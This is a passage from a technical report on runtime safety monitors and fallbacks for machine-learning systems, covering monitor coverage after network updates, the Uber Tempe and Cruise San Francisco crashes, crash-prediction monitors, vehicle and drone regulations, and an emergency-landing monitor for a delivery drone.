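| Crashes per km without the monitor | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Coverage of the monitor | 76% | 57% |
| Crashes per km with the monitor | 0.120 | 0.125 |

Further training cut the network's own crash rate by 42 per cent but left the monitored car slightly less safe. It had mainly removed crashes that the monitor could have prevented. With twice as many vehicles on the road, version 5 crashed 26 per cent less often than version 2 when neither had the monitor, but 18 per cent more often when both did. Assuming that the monitor's coverage had stayed the same would have understated version 5's monitored crash rate by 39 per cent, averaged over all traffic conditions.

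The simulated car crashed every few kilometres, far more often than any real car, and the replay method did not let the monitor cause accidents. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the effect can happen, not as an estimate of how common it is. It happened even though the monitor used a different sensor and no machine learning, so engineers who take those precautions still need to test the network and the monitor together after each update. The proof behind a Simplex monitor still holds after such updates as long as the monitor's inputs are correct, but a coverage figure that engineers have only measured may no longer be accurate.

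Some designs deliberately give up part of the separation between the safety layer and the neural networks. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) lets the safety layer use information from the networks, so the layer can no longer be assumed to be free of faults. The formal guarantee holds only if that information comes from a function, such as lane detection, that is independent of the one being checked.

Measuring a monitor's miss rate directly takes many failures. By the rule of three, showing with 95 per cent confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1 in 100 failures requires about 300 network failures, all of them caught. A network that fails once in 10,000 hours would take three million hours to produce them. Showing directly that the whole system has an undetected failure less than once in a million hours also takes three million hours without one. Measuring the network's failure rate and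 the monitor's miss rate separately therefore saves time only if developers can produce failures faster, in simulation or by damaging images, and can show that the monitor catches those about as often as it catches real ones.

### Thresholds on new data

A measured false-alarm or miss rate also depends on the data engineers used to choose the threshold. In the runway experiment, the OOD monitor rejected about 18 per cent of the images taken inside the approach cone. With the example limits of 1 per cent per statistic, it would reject at most 4 per cent of the training images. Dario and colleagues do not state the exact limits they used, but the gap suggests that images of the 79 new runways differed noticeably from those of the 22 training runways, even without fog or noise.

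Conformal prediction's guarantee applies only to data like those used for calibration, so it does not solve this problem. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) keeps the same threshold when a robot's tasks change, and tests how well the threshold works on the new tasks instead of relying on the guarantee.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) extends a guarantee on missed failures to changed conditions by including the *total variation distance* between the calibration data and the data in use. This distance is the largest amount by which any event's probability differs between the two, so a 5 per cent limit on missed failures becomes 5 per cent plus the distance. If a robot spends a quarter of its time in conditions that never occurred during calibration, the distance is at least 0.25 and the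 limit rises to 30 per cent or more. The true miss rate may be much lower, but it could also be that high under the guarantee. Engineers also have to estimate the distance, which is hard for conditions they have not yet seen.

A monitor could instead keep adjusting its threshold to the inputs it receives. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) analyses monitors that use their own decisions to update their record of normal and abnormal inputs. A wrong decision distorts the record, which makes further wrong decisions more likely. For some designs, performance collapses suddenly once the share of contaminating inputs passes a critical level, and it does not recover when the share drops back to that level. The paper's remedy, WARDEN, adds an input to the record only if the evidence for it passes a fixed limit that the record cannot change.

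## What does runtime safety require of a self-driving car?

In a car with driver assistance, an alarm can prompt the driver to take over. A driverless car has no driver to alert, so its systems have to detect a problem, choose a response and carry it out, sometimes within a second.

### Supervision on board

Developers publish little about how they supervise their driving software. Two of the fullest descriptions cover Uber's test cars and the robotaxis of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. These descriptions are public because investigators examined the systems after cars from both companies hit pedestrians.

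Extra sensors help only if the software that combines their data keeps what each one has found. Uber's car had three kinds of sensor with overlapping views: the NTSB lists one lidar with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars and eleven cameras. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night may be hard to see on camera but should still show up on radar and lidar, as the pedestrian in Tempe did. But when the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds after the radar, the software treated her as a new object and lost the radar's estimate of her speed.

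Computers, brakes and steering can fail too. Waymo's 2021 safety report describes backups for all three, including a second computer that runs all the time and can stop the car if the main one fails. It also describes a separate collision-avoidance system that monitors the road immediately around the car. The report gives no figures for how often these backups act or fail to act.

Some checks confirm that the car is within its operational design domain (ODD). Uber's software engaged only on a route the company had mapped, and it kept comparing lidar data with the map to confirm the car's position. If the car was about to leave the mapped area, the software warned the operator, then slowed the car gradually if the operator did not respond. The software had no such check for the ban on driving in heavy rain or snow. The operator was responsible for following that ban, whereas a driverless car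 has to detect the weather itself.

A collision checker, which Cruise's cars had, looks for an imminent impact whatever path the planning software has chosen. It can catch a bad plan, but if it relies on the same perception network as the planner, it will miss the same pedestrians. Uber's car, a modified Volvo, had a factory-installed system for avoiding collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, but it was designed to switch off while Uber's software was driving, so the car had no independent emergency brake.

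Remote assistance is the slowest layer. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) describes how contractors in Arizona helped Cruise cars driving in San Francisco. Nobody watched each car continuously. Staff who need several seconds to connect cannot prevent a collision but can help decide what a stopped car should do next.

### The minimal risk condition

When a driverless car cannot continue safely, its fallback should end in a *minimal risk condition*. The term comes from J3016, a vocabulary for automated driving from the engineering society SAE International. Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The risk need not be the lowest achievable, and safety is outside J3016's stated scope.

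A car needs little more than working brakes to stop in its lane, but another vehicle may run into it, and it may block an ambulance. San Francisco had already complained about Cruise cars obstructing traffic and emergency crews. The problem persists across the industry. In July 2026, the head of the US regulator NHTSA told developers to stop their cars from interfering with first responders, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

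Pulling over clears the lane, but it needs working steering, a correct map and a reliable view of the kerb. Driving on to a quieter street needs almost every system to work. In Simplex terms, each manoeuvre is a separate fallback with its own recoverable set. The monitor therefore has to determine both whether the driving software has failed and which manoeuvres are still safe.

Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes a system that made this choice after a collision. Its collision detection subsystem made the car either pull over or stay where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The report leaves the field for the defect's cause blank and does not state how often the subsystem misjudged a collision.

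Regulators have begun to use more modest language. An amendment proposed in May 2026 to the draft UN regulation on automated driving would replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in one table, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), an entry in a database of vehicle rules. "Mitigated" is more accurate because a car that has stopped on a level crossing is stable and stationary but still in danger.

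### Tempe, 2018: braking late to avoid false alarms

Uber's one-second delay was one of several rules that limited emergency braking. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking by more than 5 m/s² each second. It then withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path.

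After that second, if the car could still avoid the collision within the same two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed down gradually. The NTSB found that the system was not designed to brake fully just to make a crash less severe.

We can estimate the effect of these rules from the recorded speeds. With 1.2 seconds left, the car was doing 43 mph and was about 22 metres from the pedestrian. The estimates below ignore the brakes' short response time.

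| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| What the car did | 39 mph |
| As hard as both of Uber's limits allowed | About 35 mph |
| 7 m/s² immediately | Under 20 mph |
| 9 m/s² immediately, which police found the car could achieve on that road | None, by a narrow margin |

Removing the delay alone would therefore not have prevented the crash. The car could no longer have stopped within Uber's limits, so the software would have gone straight to the alert and the gradual slowdown. Even braking as hard as the limits allowed would have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph, because the cap on how quickly braking could increase would have kept the car from reaching 7 m/s² in time. Uber later changed the software to brake as hard as its limits allow even when that can only make a crash less severe.

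A better monitor would have acted earlier. The pedestrian's label changed for the third time around 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was still more than 70 metres away and needed only 50 metres to stop comfortably. A rule that slowed the car after three label changes could have prevented the crash without emergency braking. This is easy to see in hindsight, but labels may also change repeatedly for harmless objects, such as bushes and parked bicycles. Uber would have had to count how often this happened on ordinary drives before using such a rule.

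The operator was Uber's main fallback, and nothing in the car checked whether she was paying attention. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. The NTSB found that this made the remaining operator's task harder and removed a safeguard. Uber could review recordings of its operators but rarely did. In Tempe, the operator received an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. After the crash, Uber restored the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

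### San Francisco, 2023: a fallback that caused harm

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over. She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise and General Motors commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. It deals mainly with what Cruise told the authorities, and leaves the safety of the cars to engineers. The consultancy Exponent wrote a technical analysis, published with redactions. Koopman combined the two into a single timeline, from which these events come:

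| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal. The Cruise car is doing about 5.5 mph and accelerating |
| −4.8 | The car's predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the pedestrian |
| −2.0 | The car's software stops tracking her, apart from intermittent detections |
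| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet (6.6 metres) ahead |
| −0.41 | The collision checker predicts an impact |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip puts the car into a degraded mode |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

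Exponent calculated that the car would not have touched her if it had started braking when she entered its lane. By simple arithmetic, it needed to brake at about 5 m/s², well within a normal car's ability. The software took more than half a second to command the brakes, and in that time the car covered over four of the 6.6 metres.

There were earlier warning signs. The car had sped up by about 8 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be out of the way by the time it arrived. She then stopped in the next lane with another car heading for her. Cruise staff told investigators that it was unrealistic to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such an event. Koopman disagrees, and Exponent acknowledged that some human drivers would have braked or swerved. It is hard to say how often a monitor that reacted to every pedestrian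 stuck in a neighbouring lane would brake needlessly, but holding the car's speed steady in that situation would have had very little downside.

The dragging had a different cause. Exponent found that the car incorrectly determined where the pedestrian was, which part of the car had hit her and where the car itself was, according to the insurance trade publication Carrier Management (2024). The car's bodywork had blocked much of the lidar's view of her. The software classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was programmed to do.

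In Simplex terms, the car switched to a fallback from a state outside that fallback's recoverable set. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is under the car or directly in front of it. The software did not reliably check this before moving the car, even though it had been tracking a pedestrian seconds earlier and her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout.

The trapped pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, so one wheel spun, and the software responded to the reduced control by stopping the car. This check limited the harm, because the car might otherwise have driven on for up to 100 feet. The wheel measurement worked where cameras and lidar had failed because it did not depend on recognising a person.

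Remote staff connected too late to stop the car from pulling over. The car waited a twentieth of a second before moving again, while the staff in Arizona needed up to five seconds to connect. Koopman argues that after a suspected collision with a pedestrian, a car should not move without permission from remote staff. The stopped car would block a lane for some minutes. Quinn Emanuel's report describes the collision as the first pedestrian injury involving a Cruise car in more than five million miles, so such a rule would seldom apply, though false alarms about pedestrians would make it apply more often.

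Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars and reported that with the new version, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. Cruise spent about three weeks going through past driving data and running simulations to look for similar cases. The recall covered only what a car does after a collision. NHTSA was separately investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two reports of crashes and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

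### Can a monitor predict a driving failure?

Both cars needed an earlier warning, and researchers have been trying to train monitors that give one. In 2020, Stocco and colleagues built SelfOracle, which uses an autoencoder to measure how unfamiliar the camera images have become. They tested it in a simple driving simulator on networks that steered from camera images, adding rain, fog, snow and darkness. SelfOracle predicted 77 per cent of failures, such as leaving the road, up to six seconds ahead. However, this kind of monitor is well suited to gradually worsening weather, and it may miss a danger that looks familiar, such as a car cutting in on a sunny day.

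Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) built a monitor to locate faults in a car's perception system. It compares the outputs of different modules, such as the obstacles found by lidar and by camera, and infers from the pattern of disagreements which module has probably failed. If the monitor can tell that the camera has failed and the lidar hasn't, the car can choose a fallback that depends only on the lidar. They tested the monitor in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's driving software, and found that it could prevent some accidents with little extra computing.

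Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026), in *EvoEye*, returned to predicting crashes, again with Apollo in simulation. Their monitor reads the messages that pass between perception, prediction, planning and control, and estimates whether the car will crash within three seconds. They tested it on 100 runs of a motorway scenario, in which other vehicles cut in or braked suddenly, and 177 runs at a junction without protected turns. These are the shares of dangerous frames that each monitor caught when its threshold was set to flag about 5 per cent of safe frames:

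| Monitor | Motorway | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 23% | 22% |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | 32% | 27% |
| SelfOracle | 31% | 53% |
| The new monitor | 47% | 76% |

The two rule-based monitors did badly partly because they relied on Apollo's own estimates of where other vehicles were, which contained errors. The comparison is also a little unfair to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, because its rules assume worst-case behavior from other drivers. Most situations that break these rules end harmlessly, so a rule counts as wrong even when it works as intended.

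SelfOracle looked better when one flagged frame was enough for an alarm. On the motorway, it warned before 97 per cent of crashes, against 81 per cent for the new monitor. When an alarm required ten flagged frames in a row, SelfOracle warned before 12 per cent of crashes and the new monitor before 35 per cent. When an alarm required three in a row, the new monitor warned of the crashes it caught an average of 2.3 seconds ahead on the motorway and 2.5 seconds ahead at the junction.

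Crashes were very common in these tests, occurring in a quarter of the motorway runs and half of the junction runs. Even so, only a fifth of the frames flagged on the motorway were dangerous. If one frame in 1,000 were dangerous, which is still far more than on a real road, only about 1 per cent of the flagged frames would be dangerous.

Cheng and colleagues also used an algorithm to search simulations for scenarios in which the monitor was wrong. They added these scenarios to the training data and repeated the process for five rounds. The share of dangerous frames the monitor caught rose from 47 to 54 per cent on the motorway, but only from 76 to 78 per cent at the junction. The search varied only the speeds, positions and timing of vehicles in the same two scenarios, so it could not have found a case in which a pedestrian was thrown from another lane.

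### Monitoring end-to-end driving networks

Apollo's separate modules produce many intermediate outputs that a monitor can check. An *end-to-end* driving network turns sensor data directly into a planned path, so there may be no list of obstacles to check. *SRP* (Liang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) instead uses the network's internal values for nearby vehicles, the car itself and the road. A small add-on gives each value a risk score and combines the scores so that one very dangerous vehicle is not averaged away by twenty harmless ones.

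They tested the method in simulation on three end-to-end networks, looking for collisions, missed red lights and stop signs, and departures from the route. An alarm counted if it came within the two seconds before the failure. The table below shows the results with thresholds that flagged at most 5 per cent of safe frames. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Driving network | Failures with an alarm beforehand | Average warning, counting misses as zero | Average warning when there was an alarm |
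|---|---|---|---|
| DriveTransformer | 50% | 0.70 s | 1.4 s |
| UniAD | 73% | 1.12 s | 1.6 s |
| VAD | 71% | 1.23 s | 1.7 s |

Whether 1.4 seconds is enough depends on speed. If a car would reach a stationary obstacle in *T* seconds, and its brakes take *t* seconds to act and then slow it at a rate *b*, it can stop in time from any speed up to

*v* = 2*b*(*T* − *t*)

A warning of 1.4 seconds is enough for a car to stop from up to 14 m/s, or 32 mph, assuming half a second of delay and hard braking at 8 m/s². With gentler braking at 4 m/s², the limit falls to 16 mph. The warnings in this experiment would often be long enough for an emergency stop in a city, but not on a motorway. There would also be far too many false alarms for a car to brake hard at each one.

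Liang and colleagues chose the thresholds in the table using the test data, which is another weakness. When they fixed the thresholds beforehand on separate data, as a manufacturer would have to, their method still did best on UniAD and VAD. On DriveTransformer, it did worse than a much simpler monitor that only measures how much the car's plans and controls change from moment to moment. The simpler monitor caught 60 per cent of failures, compared with 44 per cent for their method, and raised slightly fewer false alarms.

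Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, question whether a monitor needs access to a network's internal values. They trained one monitor on VAD's internal values and another on the car's motion, the navigation command and VAD's planned path, which are all available from outside the network. Both had to predict when the planned path would differ from a human driver's by more than two metres on average. The monitor using outside information had an AUROC of 0.924, compared with 0.868 for the one using internal values. Giving a monitor both kinds of information brought no measurable improvement.

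Because a monitor that sees the planned path has an advantage in judging that path, Advani and colleagues repeated the test with outcomes that depend on things the outside monitor could not see. The outside monitor still predicted contact with the edge of the road at least as well as the other monitor. Neither monitor was good at predicting when the planned path would pass within a metre of another road user, with AUROCs of about 0.70. This result is more worrying because predicting near misses is closer to a safety monitor's purpose.

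The study covered only two networks and used recorded drives, in which the network's plans never controlled the car. Liang and colleagues tested actual failures in simulation, so the two sets of results do not conflict. But a developer who wants to read a network's internal values should first check that a monitor without access to them does worse. An outside monitor is easier to keep separate from the network, and retraining the network cannot change what the monitor's inputs mean.

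A car that predicts a hazard must also respond to it. *ARGUS* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a monitor with a fallback that can keep driving. The monitor projects the paths of the car and its surroundings three seconds ahead, and enlarges the predicted outlines of other vehicles, up to double their size, to allow for error. If enough recent checks have found a hazard, the fallback, a rule-based driver, takes over, steers around obstacles and adjusts its speed to the traffic. The network regains control only after a series of checks finds no hazard.

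In simulation with three end-to-end networks, this prevented 64 per cent of traffic violations, including collisions. The networks drove badly on their own, which left room for such a large improvement. In one of the two sets of tests, the monitor received perfect information about the car's surroundings, which no real car has.

Wang and colleagues report an F₃ score of 0.899 out of 1 for the takeover decisions. F₃ gives much more weight to catching hazards than to avoiding needless takeovers. A monitor that caught 95 per cent of hazards would get about the same score even if 40 per cent of its takeovers were needless. This weighting is reasonable when the fallback can carry on driving, because a needless takeover is then much less harmful than a needless emergency stop.

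### What must a developer show before release?

Exponent found no hardware or software failure in the Cruise car, and Uber's system reported none in the Tempe crash. The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, so following it would not have been enough to prevent either crash.

Under ISO 26262, developers grade each hazard by how severe it is, how often the situation arises and whether a driver could control it. The car has to detect a dangerous fault and reach a safe state within the *fault-tolerant time interval*, which is the time between the fault and the harm it could cause. If a steering fault could put a car into oncoming traffic in half a second, the car must detect the fault and reach a safe state in less than that. Uber's one-second delay was not a fault in this sense, because the software was working as its designers had specified.

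ISO 21448 covers this gap. It deals with functional insufficiencies, defined as those "inherent in the system that may lead to hazards" (quoted in Schotschneider et al.). Developers have to look for the conditions that trigger these insufficiencies. In Tempe, one such condition was a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk, because Uber's software predicted such pedestrians' paths without assigning them a destination. The standard also expects developers to keep looking for unknown hazards after release.

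Three newer documents build on these two. ISO/PAS 8800 applies their ideas to AI components and includes measures for when the car is in use. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design and testing of a whole automated driving system, including its fallback. UL 4600, an American standard that Koopman helped to write, requires a safety case, in which the developer states what the monitor and the fallback achieve and gives evidence for it. It sets no pass mark for a monitor and prescribes no particular technology. For Cruise, a suitable claim would have been that after a collision the car moves only if nobody is underneath it, and an assessor would have asked how the car could detect a person there.

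None of these standards is law in itself, although a regulator can accept compliance as evidence. This was the position in late 2026:

| Document | Status |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018 edition) | Voluntary standard |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Voluntary standard |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Voluntary specification, less settled than a full standard |
| ISO/TS 5083 (2025) | Voluntary technical specification |
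| UL 4600 (first published in 2020) | Voluntary standard |
| Draft UN Regulation No. 185 | Approved in June 2026 but not yet in force |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Binding law |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Binding law, with the full approval scheme due in 2027 |
| US federal rules | Binding rules on vehicle equipment and recalls, but no standard for how a driverless car must drive |

The most important change is the UN regulation, which is not yet in force. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-rules forum approved it on 24 June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the rules as the first global ones for fully autonomous driving. The text is still a draft in the United Nations' legal notice (2026), dated 30 July, and becomes a regulation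 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and even then a country can decide not to apply it.

The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers need a safety case and a safety management system, and must show that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk. According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary, the accompanying guidance covers requirements for normal driving, critical situations and failures, how far simulation results can count as evidence, and reporting after release. Negotiators were still changing the requirements for the fallback in June 2026, shortly before the vote.

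A parallel global technical regulation is meant for countries outside the UN's approval system, such as the United States. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that countries may write it into their own law, and that the draft requires each car to carry a recorder for safety-relevant data. Investigators could reconstruct the crashes in Tempe and San Francisco only because both cars had recorded such data.

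The EU took part in the June vote but already had binding rules. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires the driving system to detect when it is leaving its ODD or has a serious fault, and to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. As adopted, the regulation allowed only small series, limited for passenger cars to 1,500 a year of each type. The UK's Act requires self-driving cars to be as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and leaves the technical detail, including anything on monitors, to later rules.

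In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal equipment standards, and NHTSA can demand a recall if it finds a defect. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended requiring anyone who tests driverless cars on public roads to submit a safety self-assessment, which was voluntary at the time. In July 2026, Claims Journal reported that NHTSA planned to define the driving skills an autonomous car must have, with tests to measure them. The agency intended to ask for comments first and finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

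States have more immediate power. Arizona had no process for approving tests on safety grounds when Uber's car crashed there. California required a permit, and its Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit three weeks after the company's crash, partly because Cruise had not disclosed that the car had moved again with the pedestrian underneath.

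## What does runtime safety require of a drone that chooses where to land?

A driverless car in trouble can usually stop and stay where it is, but a drone over a city can hover only until its battery runs out, and it falls if its motors stop. The 7 kg medical delivery drone in Guerin and colleagues' 2021 case study would fall from 120 metres in about five seconds and hit the ground at 48.5 m/s (108 mph). Every fallback therefore ends with the drone on the ground, and in some emergencies its own software has to choose where.

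### A forced landing, step by step

Suppose the drone loses its radio link and its satellite positioning halfway through a delivery. The motors and flight controls still work, but the drone can no longer find its way home. In the design that Guerin and colleagues tested in 2022, it then goes through these steps:

1. A camera tilted at 45 degrees takes a picture of the ground.
2. A perception network gives every pixel one of eight labels: building, road, parked car, moving car, tree, low vegetation, human or background.
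3. The software forbids roads, cars and buildings. It keeps only points with none of these inside a safety radius, which was 2 metres in the tests, multiplied by 1.7 to allow for errors in height and camera angle.
4. Up to tens of thousands of neighbouring points can remain, so the software groups them into regions and picks a few zones to represent each region.
5. It ranks these zones by a hazard score.
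6. A safety monitor checks the best zone. If the monitor accepts it, the drone flies there and opens a parachute. If not, the monitor checks the next zone on the list.
7. If the monitor rejects every zone, the drone opens the parachute where it is.

The hazard score is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is the zone's average penalty divided by 3, where low vegetation has a penalty of 0, people 1, background 2 and trees 3. The second is 1 if the nearest forbidden pixel is 2 metres from the zone's centre, and falls steadily to 0 at 6 metres. A zone that is 80 per cent low vegetation and 20 per cent trees, with a road 4 metres from its centre, scores (0.2 + 0.5)/2 = 0.35.

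People are not on the forbidden list, because the drone comes down under a parachute. A lawn with people on a third of its area, well away from any road, would score only 0.06 and rank above the zone in the example. That ranking is defensible only if the parachute opens reliably. Buildings are forbidden as a precaution, because the network cannot distinguish a roof from a façade, and a drone that hits a façade may go out of control.

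The battery limits how many times the drone can try to find a landing site. In the 2022 tests, the fastest monitor added about 2 seconds per image and the slowest about 36. A drone with 60 seconds of hovering to spare could check about 28 images with the fastest monitor but only one with the slowest, not counting the time the perception network needs.

Height is also limited. From high up, the camera covers more ground, but each zone fills fewer pixels. Lower down, it shows fewer zones in more detail. If none of them is suitable, the drone has to use energy to climb again or open its parachute with less height left for it to work.

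Wind matters most after the parachute opens. If the drone sinks at a speed *u* from a height *h* in a wind of speed *w*, it drifts

drift = *hw*/*u*

A drone that opens its parachute at 50 metres and sinks at 5 m/s in a 5 m/s breeze lands 50 metres downwind, so a 2-metre safety radius does not protect against drift. The drone would have to aim upwind, open the parachute much lower, or use a far larger clear area. The 2022 tests scored each zone as if the drone came down exactly there, although Guerin and colleagues' 2021 criteria require the distance from roads to allow for drift.

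### Four fallbacks

An emergency landing is one of four responses in the 2021 design. The drone chooses among them according to what still works:

| Situation | Fallback | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An outside service, such as positioning, drops out for a while | Hover | Uses up the battery |
| The link is gone for good, or something on board has failed, but navigation works | Return to base | A longer flight over the city in a damaged aircraft |
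| Navigation has failed, but the drone can still control its path | Emergency landing | Relies on a neural network |
| The drone can neither continue nor land safely | Flight termination: stop the motors and open the parachute | The drone lands wherever it happens to come down |

Each of these fallbacks has its own recoverable set, and the sets shrink as the flight goes on. If the drone needs four minutes of battery to get home and has six left, it can hover for at most two minutes before it can no longer get home. The monitor therefore has to end the hover while a better fallback than the parachute is still available.

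A drone that returns to base doesn't need a neural network to interpret the ground. Maps can reduce that need in an emergency landing. Guerin and colleagues describe earlier systems that use public maps to choose sites far from buildings and power lines, and one that adds mobile-phone data to estimate where people are at that time of day. But a drone that has lost its position can't locate itself on a map, and the 2021 design reserves emergency landing for that situation, so the drone has to rely on its camera.

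Some earlier landing systems used the camera to find roads, because they are flat, while others used it to avoid them. Guerin and colleagues concluded that drones should avoid roads in cities, because their hazard analysis ranks a landing in traffic as the worst outcome.

### Could an emergency landing help a drone get permission to fly?

European rules divide drone flights into three categories. Light drones that stay away from people need no permission. The heaviest, and those that fly over crowds or carry passengers or dangerous goods, need certification like that of crewed aircraft. Most delivery drones are in the middle category, called "specific", and their operators have to carry out a Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). JARUS, a group of aviation authorities, publishes the method.

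SORA rates the risk to people on the ground from the drone's size, its impact energy and the number of people below. It rates the risk of mid-air collision separately. Operators can lower the ground rating with approved mitigations, and the two ratings together then determine how much evidence of safety they have to produce. The medical drone started with a ground rating of 6 on a scale from 1 to 8. Guerin and colleagues found that none of the three mitigations in the 2019 version could lower it:

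- **Keeping away from people:** the operator shows in advance that few people are under the route. Over a city this is not possible.
- **Softening the impact:** a parachute cuts the severity of hitting a pedestrian from 4 to 2 on a five-point scale, but a landing on a busy road stays at 5.
- **An emergency response plan:** calling for help or clearing the area takes too long, because a drone that lands in traffic causes an accident almost immediately.

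The operator would have had to meet every safety objective on SORA's list, most of them at a high level. Guerin and colleagues expected the cost to be prohibitive. They proposed counting an emergency landing as an active form of the first mitigation, in which the drone finds an empty place during the flight instead of the operator choosing an empty route beforehand. Their criteria have three levels:

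| Level | What the landing system has to do | What evidence the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Choose zones without high-risk areas, in the city, season, time of day and height of the planned flights | The operator's own declaration |
| Medium | Also allow for single failures, wind, delays and the aircraft's behaviour | Tests on public data and on local video that the authority has checked, plus a safety monitor on any machine-learning function |
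| High | The same as medium | Also validation by an independent third party, in a wide range of light and weather |

A small drone with the same camera as the delivery drone could fly the route first to record the local video, at much less risk to anyone below.

The monitor requirement is the weak point because it sets no numerical standard. An operator must have a monitor that ensures proper behaviour, but a monitor that misses one unsafe zone in three could meet that wording as easily as one that misses one in a thousand.

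In 2024, JARUS released version 2.5 of SORA, which no longer lets an emergency plan reduce the ground risk rating but allows a limited reduction for observing the ground during the flight and steering away from people. This is closer to the 2021 proposal, though watching the route is easier than choosing a landing place after a failure.

SORA also requires *containment*, which means keeping the drone from leaving its approved area and entering places where more people may be at risk. At the stricter level in the 2019 version, a drone may leave that area less than once in 10,000 flight hours, and any software whose errors could send it beyond the surrounding buffer must follow a recognised development standard. A landing network could make such an error by choosing a lawn outside the boundary. The simplest remedy is a conventional *geofence*, a position check that overrules the network at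 the boundary, but it needs a working position sensor.

### From a Bayesian monitor to a measured one

The 2021 monitor is *Bayesian* in the sense that it treats the network's answer as uncertain and estimates how uncertain it is. It does this with Monte Carlo dropout, using ten runs per image. For each pixel it takes the average road score *μ* and the standard deviation *σ* of the ten scores, and accepts the pixel as safe only if

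*μ* + 3*σ* ≤ 0.125

With eight categories, pure guessing would give each one a score of 0.125. If a pixel's road score averages 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.02, the average plus three standard deviations is 0.11, which is below 0.125, so the pixel passes. With the same average but a standard deviation of 0.04, the sum is 0.17 and the monitor rejects the pixel. The pixel has to pass this test for roads, parked cars and moving cars.

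The monitor needed over a minute on a workstation graphics card to make ten runs on a full 3,840 by 2,160 image. Guerin and colleagues therefore had the ordinary network propose a landing zone first, then gave the monitor only a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel patch around it. This cut the time to just under five seconds, though a medium-sized drone carries a less powerful computer than the workstation.

The 2021 paper tried this on two pictures. In 2022, Guerin and colleagues measured how well it and two alternatives worked on 70 pictures from UAVid, a collection of city images taken from a height of about 50 metres. They had trained the network on 200 other pictures from the same collection. Neither study involved flying a drone.

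The simplest alternative is to check the proposed zone again in more detail. The network takes about a minute to process a full-resolution picture, so it first processes a version shrunk to 1,024 by 576 pixels. The *local high-definition* monitor then runs the same network on the full-resolution patch around the zone and rejects the zone if a forbidden category appears.

The other alternative, a *classification hierarchy*, considers which categories the network is hesitating between. If a pixel could be either a tree or a person, both are permitted and the pixel passes. If it could be either a tree or a road, the monitor rejects the zone. Guerin and colleagues added this check and Monte Carlo dropout to the high-definition one, separately and together:

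| Monitor | Unsafe zones rejected | Safe zones rejected | Safety gain from the monitor | Added time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High definition | 82% | 11% | 0.144 | 2.1 s |
| High definition and hierarchy | 90% | 19% | 0.122 | 2.5 s |
| High definition and dropout | 82% | 11% | 0.148 | 34.5 s |
| All three | 91% | 21% | 0.132 | 36.4 s |

The safety gain here is the average reduction in the true hazard of the place where the drone ends up. A place containing anything from a forbidden category has a true hazard of 1, and any other place has a hazard of at most 0.5, depending on what is there.

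Dropout, the core of the 2021 proposal, took 16 times as long as the high-definition check alone and caught no more unsafe zones. Guerin and colleagues suggest that dropout may not have helped because their network has only two layers with dropout, whereas the theory assumes it after every layer. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this implementation than against the method.

The hierarchy caught more unsafe zones but made the final choice of landing place slightly worse. Each safe zone that the monitor rejects brings the drone closer to its last resort, a parachute landing on whatever is below. A stricter monitor can therefore be less safe, contrary to the usual intuition. The study found this only because it followed each decision through to a landing place.

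### Fog, blur and broken cameras

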